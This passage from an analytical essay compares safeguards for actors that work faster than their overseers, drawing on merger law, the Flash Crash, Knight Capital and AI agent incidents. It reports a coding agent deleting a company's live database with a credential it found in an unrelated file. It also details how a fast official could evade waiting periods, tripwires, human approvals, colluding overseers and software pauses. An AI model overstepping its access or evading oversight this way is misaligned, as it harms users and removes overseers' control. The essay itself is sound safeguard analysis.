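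Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. If either agency asks for more documents, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. Companies face fines for every day they break the rule. During the wait, the agencies can ask a court for an injunction, so the judge rules while the companies are still separate.

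In their annual reports, the two agencies say that the law has eliminated the midnight merger. They have an interest in saying so, but independent evidence also suggests that the law matters. In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold for deals from $15 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors became more common among those deals, apparently because companies had noticed the lack of scrutiny.

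Wollmann's result can't separate the effect of the wait from that of the notice, since the exempt companies didn't have to wait or give notice. Notice may account for much of the effect, because the agencies could still sue over smaller deals and rarely did. The wait is also a small burden for most companies. The agencies request more documents for fewer than one reported deal in 20, so they concentrate on the few that could do lasting harm.

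### The European standstill

A similar problem arose when European governments bought goods and services. A losing bidder could ask a court to cancel an unfair choice of winner, but once the parties had signed the contract, many courts would not cancel it and the bidder could claim only damages. Some authorities signed as fast as they could, which officials in Brussels called a "race to signature".

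In September 1996 the Austrian government chose a supplier for a motorway data system and signed the contract the same day. The other bidders found out from the press. In the resulting case, *Alcatel Austria*, the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that bidders must be able to challenge a choice of supplier before a signed contract makes it final.

A 2007 EU directive turned this principle into a standstill. After telling the bidders who has won and why, the authority must wait at least 10 days before signing, or 15 if it sends the news by post. If a bidder applies for review in that time, the standstill automatically continues at least until the reviewing body decides whether to grant interim measures. An authority that signs anyway risks having the contract cancelled.

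Because the extension is automatic, the bidder only has to file the challenge on time and does not have to prove irreparable harm within hours, as the Venezuelan detainees did. The authority then has a reason to want a quick decision, whereas in the deportation case each hour of argument gave the government more time to fly the detainees out.

The European Commission evaluated the rules in 2017 and concluded that they worked well enough to leave unchanged. Most of the people it consulted thought the rules had made buying fairer and more open. But countries kept records in different ways, and the cost and length of reviews varied widely. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that bidders use the system than of how many unfair contracts it prevents.

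American courts have since moved toward a similar rule for deportations. The White House had published the March 2025 proclamation only 92 minutes before the first plane left. That May, in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that even about 24 hours' notice was too short when it didn't explain how to contest a removal. The Court also treated a lower court's 14 hours of inaction as a refusal to protect the detainees, which let it step in without waiting for that court to rule.

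The rule remains contested in other deportation cases. In September 2026 an appeals court required "a meaningful opportunity to contest" removal to a country where a person has no ties, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump's third-country deportation policy*. The Supreme Court then let the removals continue while it considers whether they are legal, according to Law360's *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now*. If the government loses, it will again have to look for people it has already sent abroad.

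### Emergency exceptions

Every waiting period needs exceptions, because some decisions can't wait. European authorities can skip the open competition, and with it the standstill, in cases of extreme urgency that they could not have foreseen. Many did so in 2020 to buy masks and ventilators. But an official who wants to avoid review can call an ordinary decision urgent.

The exceptions can become large in American rulemaking. An agency can skip the public notice and comments that McCubbins and colleagues described if it has "good cause", meaning that notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Some subjects, such as military and foreign affairs, are exempt.

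The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules and about 44 percent of other rules published from 2003 through 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Major rules are mostly those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O’Connell, 2007) found that rulemaking without prior comment had grown across a wide range of agencies between 1983 and 2003.

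These figures overstate the abuse, since many of the exempt rules are routine, such as closing part of a river for a fireworks display. In other cases Congress told an agency to skip the step or set a deadline too short for it. But when a third of major rules arrive without warning, an overseer can't easily tell which were real emergencies.

Agencies can also follow every step of the procedure and still use it to avoid control. In *Bending the Rules* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Potter describes "procedural politicking", in which officials choose when to propose a rule, how long to take comments and how to write it up. They tend to speed up while the president, Congress and the courts are friendly and slow down when they are not, which lets them act when overseers are least likely to object.

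The political scientist Shapiro, in *The Revenge of the Enacting Coalition*, accepts much of this but points to limits. During the first Trump administration, courts repeatedly struck down policies because agencies had skipped required steps or given poor reasons. The Supreme Court kept a citizenship question off the 2020 census because the agency had given poor reasons for adding it. Shapiro adds that career staff, who knew the procedures well, might have helped the administration avoid such defeats if it had not treated them as enemies. An emulated official could learn the procedures as thoroughly in a few calendar days, and would be much less likely to lose on a technicality.

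The census ruling came before the government had printed the forms, so the court could prevent the change rather than undo it. When an agency claims a good-cause exception, it usually decides for itself that there is an emergency and puts the rule into effect, and a court reviews its justification months later. Even then, judges sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it, because people have already begun to rely on it.

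## Automated systems that act faster than their supervisors

The judge in the deportation case had several hours in which an order could still turn the planes around. Trading programs and AI agents can do serious damage in minutes or seconds. They are the only existing actors that work far faster than the people responsible for them, so their accidents are the closest we have to a test of whether supervisors at human speed can stop a fast actor and how much they can repair afterward.

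### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below its opening level. Most of the drop happened within minutes, and the index soon regained much of the loss. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* and published their main findings that September.

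The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt, and many buyers had withdrawn.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency trading firms, which had been buying, start to sell, and the price falls about 3 percent in four minutes |
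| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price drops another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| After 2:45 | Many individual stocks keep falling, some of them to a penny |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
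| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to keep sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth, so it didn't mean there were plenty of buyers, as heavy trading usually does. The program still sold faster as volume rose. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas in another large sale within the previous 12 months, the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

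The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the sale as legitimate hedging against losses on shares the company held. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but the timing gives it some support. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was collapsing and about 40,000 in the next six minutes, while the price was mostly rising. A large sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash when there were buyers.

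### What the five-second pause did

CME's software looks for chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next one. When the software calculates that a chain would move the price too far, it stops trading before the chain can run. On May 6 it did this without anyone having to notice the danger or discuss a response.

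CME Group credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but hardly enough for a person to think, so the first help probably came from other fast programs and from traders already watching the screen. A pause of that length would give an official running at *s* = 120 ten subjective minutes, but it would be useless to an oversight committee, which needs a pause that lasts until its members can meet.

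One recovery can't prove that the pause worked, since the price may have been about to turn anyway. Individual stocks make the case a little stronger, because they had no common pause and many reached their worst prices after the E-Mini had begun to recover.

However, some of the trouble in those stocks came from other automatic safeguards. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but unlike the futures exchange's pause, which had stopped everyone at once, these separate stops removed most of the buyers while sellers kept selling.

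Regulators changed the rules for stocks within weeks of the flash crash on May 6, 2010. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the new circuit breaker, which automatically halted trading in a stock on every American exchange for five minutes if its price rose or fell 10 percent within five minutes. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on. An overseer who froze only one of an official's accounts would have the same problem, because the official could still use the others.

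### Cancelling trades

When real buyers withdrew, many sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as a penny a share that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the stocks' prices minutes before.

After the market closed that day, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator agreed to cancel those trades. They used existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Cancellation was also easy in practice, because American stock trades then took three business days to settle and the shares and money had not yet changed hands.

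The exchanges chose the 60 percent line for canceling trades only after the crash. Somebody who had sold a $40 stock for $15 got it back, but somebody who had sold it for $17 did not. During the crash, traders did not know which trades would be canceled. A trader who bought a collapsing stock and sold something else to balance the risk could lose the first trade to cancellation and be stuck with the second. Some traders told the regulators that this worry had kept them from buying, so a power to undo trades can discourage buying when it is most needed.

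CME Group called for uniform standards for canceling trades, set in advance, and the SEC soon approved clearer ones. For instance, if a disruption affected more than 20 stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from a reference price.

### Whether circuit breakers help or bring selling forward

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and buyers time to arrive. But sellers who expect a halt may rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes the price toward the level that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how this could happen, and economists now call it the magnet effect.

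A rule that took effect in China in January 2016 paused stock trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. On January 7, the rule's fourth trading day, the index fell 5 percent within a quarter of an hour of opening. After the pause, the loss reached 7 percent in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency, but the two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had to do it quickly.

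The American market-wide rule leaves more room between thresholds. It halts trading for 15 minutes when the index falls 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and closes the market at 20 percent. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped design and run the system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts.

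Halts in individual stocks have a more mixed record. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared trading on Nasdaq with and without the pauses that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. The pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders find a sensible price, but afterward prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by trading both, which is hard when trading in either one keeps stopping. Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate for investors that day.

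The evidence favors some kind of halt over none in a sudden collapse, but an official who knew that reaching a spending total would trigger a suspension might behave like the Chinese sellers and rush everything through just before it. At *s* = 120, each minute of warning gives the official two hours to prepare. The official would gain less by rushing if the payment system simply rejected any payment that would cross the limit. American exchanges made a similar change in 2013, when they began to block trades outside a moving price band and to halt a stock only if its price stayed at the edge of the band.

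### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers respond to price moves, so they can miss a firm that is ruining itself through the volume of its trades. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of one of its programs. The details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

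The program took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. It still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept track of this total and didn't test whether the old code still worked without it.

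In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the instruction that started the new function on seven servers started Power Peg on the eighth.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders repeatedly because it received no signal that they were complete. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

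From 8:01 that morning, Knight's own systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the program and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Reading them could have given staff 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost Knight any money.

Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any system that could stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also received several kinds of trades, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from.

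Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the cause while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the old code run there too and sent out even more orders.

People noticed the problem almost at once, and disconnecting the program would have been quick, so most of the reply lag was time spent working out what was wrong. They could have disconnected the program before they understood the problem. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's own limit would have acted in about one second.

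The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems needed protection against bad orders. A committee that writes a new rule each time an official surprises it could make the same mistake.

Rules on circuit breakers and cancelled trades did little for Knight. The SEC lists 37 stocks in which Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved more than 10 percent. Knight's program had traded 154 stocks, so a breaker set at 10 percent would probably not have halted trading in most of them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 percent. Counterparties in the remaining trades had dealt at fairly normal prices and could expect those trades to stand. The losses pushed Knight to the edge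 of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with another firm the year after the losses.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

AI agents can now do similar damage outside financial markets. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

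The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a login failed, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It did this with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the ordinary backups seemed to disappear along with the data.

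Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, about 65 times as long as the deletion had taken. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

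Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane announcing this on April 27, three days after the deletion. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption for PocketOS's customers.

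Crane says every Railway key had unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. More importantly, Abdelwahab explains that Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, which Crane's post does not mention. Deletions sent by a program took effect immediately, and the agent used that route. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

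If a government required a 48-hour wait before closing an account through the usual form, an official who had read all the manuals would look for a command that skipped the form. The PocketOS agent found such a command, though as far as anyone knows it was not trying to avoid the delay.

The other recent accidents are less well documented. In September 2026 a developer said that another agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but later removed the post (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The next month, an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to recut the whole season from raw footage (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.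 If the reports are right, PocketOS recovered its work and the producers did not because of where their copies were stored, and a faster human response would have made little difference in either case.

### Errors compared with strategies

The agent that deleted the PocketOS database finished before anyone could respond, so it met the condition for pre-emption without planning to. But it did nothing to prevent the recovery. Knight's program likewise did not hide its orders, and the selling program in the Flash Crash did not wait for a moment when the exchange could not pause. An official who wanted a result to last could study the automatic limits and stay just below them, or look for the disaster backups first.

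One trader in the Flash Crash, Navinder Sarao, did have a strategy. Working from London, he used a program to place large E-Mini sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them, so that it looked as if many people wanted to sell. According to the US government, he ran the program for more than two hours that day and switched it off at about 2:40, just before the worst of the fall. Economists doubt that he did much to cause the crash. The exchange paused the market within seconds of the collapse, but prosecutors didn't charge Sarao until April 2015, almost five years later. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

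Supervisors in the other cases also had advantages that an official might take away. Knight's staff could shut down their own program at any time, and it had no allies or legal arguments. Railway's engineers wanted to help. An official who had carried out a transfer of power might control the off switch, the backups or the people who look after them.

Cancellation would be harder too. Traders on an exchange agree in advance that it may cancel trades made at absurd prices. The companies that signed long contracts with the investment fund agreed to no such rule, so a court might make the fund compensate them if it cancelled. A government could put a cancellation clause in every contract its official signs, though other parties would probably charge more for the risk, and the clause would cover only things that people can hand back.

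## Safeguards that do not depend on a quick human reaction

A cancellation clause protects a government even if nobody reads the contract until days after an official signs it, because the clause is already in the contract. Overseers who can't react quickly need more protections they can set up in advance.

### Waiting periods for acts that are hard to reverse

If the fund's Friday-evening contracts had no legal force for their first ten days, a court order six days later would still come four days before they took effect. The official couldn't shorten the wait by thinking faster, because it is set in calendar time.

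A waiting period therefore blocks pre-emption directly. It also makes acceptance less likely, because the committee decides before the fund has paid deposits or the contractors have a deal to defend. Governments already use such waits for large mergers and public contracts.

To keep the waits for acts that need them, the fund could sort acts with two questions.

| Question | Example of a "yes" | Consequence |
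|---|---|---|
| Does the act change the overseers' powers, information or access, or who controls the official's computers? | Changing the auditors' passwords | A 30-day wait, then no effect without a vote in favor |
| If not, would undoing the act after ten days be impossible, or cost more than 2 percent of the sum involved? | Publishing a secret, or signing a contract with a 30 percent cancellation penalty | A ten-day wait, during which any one overseer can block the act until the next meeting |
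| Neither | Buying government bonds that the fund can easily resell | No wait |

The vote in favor protects against a transfer of power, since the overseers keep their access if they do nothing.

Someone other than the official has to answer these questions and judge related acts together, because small changes can add up. In doubtful cases, the official should have to show that the act is reversible. McCubbins and colleagues note that American law similarly requires drug makers to prove a product safe before selling it, whereas somebody has to prove an ordinary chemical dangerous before the government can ban it.

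The official could also defeat the wait by filing more proposals than the committee can read. If the members can study five proposals a week, they can get through about seven in ten days. If the official filed 200 on the same morning, most would take effect unread, so the rule needs a limit of about seven pending proposals at a time. Public notice would help too. McCubbins and colleagues compare complaints from people whom a policy affects to fire alarms, which save politicians from having to watch an agency constantly. These complaints are useful only if politicians can still act on them, as they can during a waiting period.

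Emergencies are the hardest case for this safeguard. Suppose one Friday evening a bank holding $1 billion of the fund's money seems about to fail. The official should be able to move the money at once to an account in the fund's own name at the central bank, because that leaves the committee with all its choices. The government could list protective steps like this in advance and let the official use them for 72 hours before the committee has to renew the power. No emergency should excuse the official from the 30-day rule.

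Whether the wait is worth its cost depends on how often emergencies happen and how far the government trusts the official. Suppose an emergency occurs every two years and a ten-day delay costs $40 million each time, or an average of $20 million a year. If the wait prevents an irreversible act that would lose $1 billion, it pays for itself only when the chance of such an act is above 2 percent a year. Now suppose the emergency rule removes nine tenths of the cost of delay, but an official could misuse it to get one in ten harmful acts past the committee. The break-even chance falls to just over 0.2 percent. The government would then do better without the wait only if it were more than 99.7 percent sure each year that its official would not attempt such an act.

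Some emergencies call for an irreversible act, such as selling assets before a market collapses. A human duty officer would have to decide within minutes whether to approve it, and would sometimes decide wrongly.

### Leaving the final step to a person

A waiting period runs out by itself if nobody objects, so for the most dangerous actions a government may want nothing to happen until a living person acts. The fund could give physical keys to two employees and set its payment system to require both keys for any large transfer. An official who finished planning on Friday night would then have to wait for the key holders to come to work on Monday.

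This blocks pre-emption, and it blocks a transfer of power if the same keys protect passwords and appointments. It doesn't help with acceptance, and may make that problem worse, because the committee will find it harder to disown an act that its own staff approved. It also fails if there is a way around the keys, like the program command that let the PocketOS agent skip its host's 48-hour delay.

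The main risk is that approval becomes routine. Suppose a living official would make five major decisions a day. At *s* = 120, an emulated official could make 600. A key holder working an eight-hour day would then have 48 seconds for each. Nobody can judge a twenty-year contract in 48 seconds, so the key holders would soon approve whatever arrived. With a limit of 12 decisions a day, they would have 40 minutes for each, but the official would have to leave many good decisions unmade.

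More time doesn't guarantee more scrutiny, particularly if the official is nearly always right. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are still looking. The fund could include test proposals that break its rules, with a safeguard to stop any that are approved. It could also assign key holders at random, so that the official can't spend subjective months preparing an argument for one particular person.

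Even an inattentive key holder restrains an official more than no key holder at all. An official with sole control of the payment system can act at any time, but one who needs approval must wait when the key holder is away at weekends, and the key holder might refuse something outrageous. Critics of human approval would say that a rubber stamp is worse than nothing, because it reassures the public and gives the official someone to blame. That is a good reason to measure how often key holders catch the planted proposals and to publish the results.

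### Tripwires

A tripwire replaces a decision made under pressure with one overseers made earlier. The best-known examples are military. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, far too few to defend it. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 1966 that the troops still protected the city, because their governments would have to fight if they died.

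Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that small forces like this rarely deter anyone. One reason is that deaths don't always produce a demand for war. In October 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The other is that an attacker may expect to finish before help arrives and then be too well placed to dislodge.

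Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and Stalin refused, giving the troops as a key reason. By September North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 remained. In April 1950 Stalin agreed to an invasion, telling Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". North Korea attacked that June.

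The case fits the argument, though Stalin also had political reasons to change his mind, and Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war. The small force failed to deter an attack, even though the United States intervened in 1950 and the North failed to conquer the South. Reiter and Poast cite archives suggesting that Soviet leaders never planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

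Others have more confidence in small forces. Altman calls tripwires often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, though he warns that placing one can provoke the other side. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism does constrain a government once its soldiers are in danger. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) found that American allies since the Second World War faced more challenges when a larger share of US forces was near their territory but not on it, while forces on an ally's territory strengthened deterrence. This supports stationing troops on an ally's territory, but it doesn't show that a few are enough.

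Survey experiments have tested whether the public would react as Schelling expected. Political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave describe one in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They showed 1,200 people five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 details.

| Detail of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support for intervening |
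|---|---|---|
| Thousands, or tens of thousands, of US troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 points |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 points |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 points |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 points |
| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | −17 points |

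In these scenarios nobody had attacked the American troops, so the tripwire had not really gone off. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) then tested scenarios in which the troops were attacked. Support for escalation rose only modestly, apparently more from a wish for revenge than from concern about the country's reputation.

Public reactions to an imagined war are weak evidence of how a committee would decide about a contract, but the results suggest that overseers will care more about whether a response has few drawbacks and is likely to work than about the official's defiance. A tripwire that only sends the committee an alert meant to provoke it is like the few hundred Americans left in Korea. A payment system that refuses the transfer is more like the 20,000, because it stops the act regardless of how the committee feels about it.

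A software tripwire can refuse a payment or freeze an account within a second, which is two minutes to an official at *s* = 120. That is fast enough to block pre-emption, and also a transfer of power if the tripwire covers passwords and audit records. It helps against acceptance too, because a majority of the committee already agreed to the freeze when it set up the tripwire, so it doesn't need to find one on Monday.

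Most of the disruption comes from false alarms. Suppose the official makes 2,000 payments a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. That is two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, compared with perhaps one real violation. If each alarm froze all the official's powers for four hours, the official would lose a third of every day. Staff would probably start clearing alarms without looking, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored the automatic emails.

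The response should match the strength of the evidence. An unusual payment might justify holding that one payment until the next morning. An attempt to lock out the auditors might justify freezing everything, because an honest official would hardly ever do that by accident. The first response should also be easy to undo, so it should never include deleting the emulation.

An official who knows the thresholds can stay just below them. Limits on weekly or monthly totals make this harder than limits on single payments do. The official could also set off harmless alarms on purpose until the committee relaxed the rule, so any change to a tripwire should also go through the 30-day wait, during which someone may notice the pattern. These measures won't catch an official who finds an act nobody thought to forbid, so tripwires work best for a short list of known dangers.

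### Overseers who are also fast

An overseer running at *s* = 120 could carry out a 40-hour review in 20 minutes. This safeguard comes closest to restoring ordinary supervision, in which somebody reads a proposal, asks questions and can reject it before the official acts. It blocks pre-emption and can block a transfer of power by noticing the early steps. It does little about acceptance, since the living committee still has to decide whether to reverse anything that gets through.

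Fast overseers would be expensive. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, adding three overseers as fast as the official would roughly quadruple the computing bill.

Extra overseers add less protection if they share blind spots. Suppose each of three overseers misses a tenth of harmful acts. If their mistakes were independent, one harmful act in a thousand would get past all three. But if 4 percent of harmful acts would fool anyone with the same training, at least 4 percent will get through no matter how many overseers with that training the government runs. Three copies of one person would be the worst choice, so the government should emulate people with different professions and loyalties, and might let the political opposition choose one of them.

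Collusion is harder to prevent. In one calendar year, the official and the overseers would work together for 120 subjective years, while the committee that appointed them would seem hardly to move. They might come to trust one another much more than they trusted the committee, even if nobody offered a bribe.

The government could replace the overseers every week, but a week is still 2.3 subjective years for them. It could instead start each review with a fresh copy of the overseer, saved before the overseer met the official. A fresh copy has no friendship with the official to protect, but it also can't remember how the official misled the previous copy, so an argument that worked once would work every time. Ending the copies afterward might also be wrong if emulations matter morally as people do.

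Living auditors can't follow all the work of fast overseers, but they can judge an overseer's track record without being fast. Suppose 2 percent of an overseer's approvals are wrong, and auditors recheck 20 random approvals each week. After ten weeks, they have a 98 percent chance of having drawn at least one bad approval. But random checks would almost certainly miss a single betrayal among thousands of honest decisions.

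The best protection against fast overseers colluding with the official is to let them stop an act but never authorize one that would otherwise need a waiting period or a human key. Then, even if they all collude, the government is no worse off than it would be without them, as long as it hasn't relaxed its other safeguards. A hostile overseer could still block good decisions, but the committee could reverse those blocks on Monday.

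### Promising in advance to undo the act

The safeguards so far try to stop an act before it is complete. A credible promise of reversal is meant to remove the official's hope that overseers will accept the act once it is done. Altman similarly recommends responding to the threat of land grabs by concentrating on deterrence and reversal instead of trying to defend every place that someone might seize.

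The promise is hard to keep. In the earlier example, a province is worth 10 and costs 8 to conquer and 5 to govern. After an unauthorized conquest, an empire that gives the province back ends up 5 worse off than one that keeps it. But even if the empire keeps the land, each such conquest leaves it 3 worse off than if the conquest had never happened. Giving up the first province is therefore worthwhile if it deters at least two more conquests. Punishing only the officer may not be enough, as Russia found after it dismissed Cherniaev but kept Tashkent.

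A legislature can make the promise easier to keep by changing what happens if it does nothing. It could pass a law making unauthorized acts void unless it votes to approve them within 30 days. If overseers disagreed and failed to approve an act, it would then lapse instead of remaining in force. In the clean-air example with three legislators, C could not restore the original bargain because both of the others preferred what the agency had done. Under this law, the agency's policy would lapse if C did not propose a vote.

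The law would sometimes frustrate a majority that sincerely liked the result, and legislators might then repeal the law. McCubbins and colleagues describe how Congress deals with a similar temptation by putting many restrictions on agencies into one spending bill. Members who would like to break one restriction may still vote for the whole package. Commitments can also weaken as politics changes. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), which surveyed American voters about defending South Korea, raises the concern that partisan divisions could weaken promises to allies. But an official at *s* = 120 who hoped for a friendlier government after an election two years away would have to wait 240 subjective years, unless the official slowed down or paused.

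Reversal also hurts people who dealt with the official in good faith. A public register of what the official may sign would let a contractor check first, and a contractor who ignored it would have less claim to compensation. Some companies might still refuse to deal with the fund or charge it more. No law can void the publication of a secret, so reversal can't replace a waiting period for acts that can't be undone.

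### Pausing the official

A government can pause an emulation and restart it from the same moment. The speedup gives the official no advantage during a pause, since the committee could deliberate for a month while the official had no time to think. A suspended living official, by contrast, can still telephone allies and prepare a defense.

Pausing an emulated official, like suspending the official's signing powers, mainly prevents the next act. It can also interrupt a transfer of power that takes several steps. But it doesn't stop payments the official has scheduled or programs left running, so a useful pause has to freeze those too.

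Whether a pause comes in time depends on the act. Suppose the official begins the six hours of digital steps needed to move the fund's money, an alarm goes off at once, and a duty officer pauses the official 20 minutes later. The official has had 40 subjective hours to react, but more than five and a half hours of steps remain. If nobody is on duty until Monday, the pause comes far too late. Even a 20-minute response is too slow to stop the official from publishing a secret, which takes seconds.

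Pausing the official outside the committee's 40-hour working week would close the weekend gap and cut the average speedup over the whole week from 120 to about 29. A less restrictive option is to let the official keep thinking at night and on weekends but suspend all its powers to act. It would still return on Monday with months of new plans, so this works only if somebody is watching when its powers are restored.

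Anyone who can pause the official can abuse that ability. A minister might pause an official who was investigating the minister's friends, or pause one just before a deadline the official wanted to meet. A long pause would amount to dismissal without a hearing. The government could let any one of several overseers start a pause of up to 72 hours, but require a majority vote and published reasons to extend it. During the pause, the official's powers should go to a deputy the legislature has chosen in advance, so that the person who orders the pause doesn't gain them. Nobody should be able to edit the emulation while it is paused and can't object.

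An official might discourage pauses by becoming indispensable, for example by being the only one who understands the payment system. Regular practice pauses would reveal this early, while the committee could still train other people.

The pause also has to work when the official doesn't want it to. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favor open research and software for brain emulation. They argue that openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. If insecurity is that deep, an official might be able to disable a software pause, so a government should at least have a power switch that living people control and no program can override.

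### What slow checks cost

This caution could waste the speed for which the government appointed the official. Suppose a project has five steps that are hard to reverse. Each step depends on the result of the one before and takes 60 days of thought at human speed. A living official would need 300 days. An official at *s* = 120 would need 2.5 days without waiting periods, or 52.5 days with a ten-day wait after each step. The project would still finish almost six times faster than at human speed, but the waits would take up 95 percent of the time.

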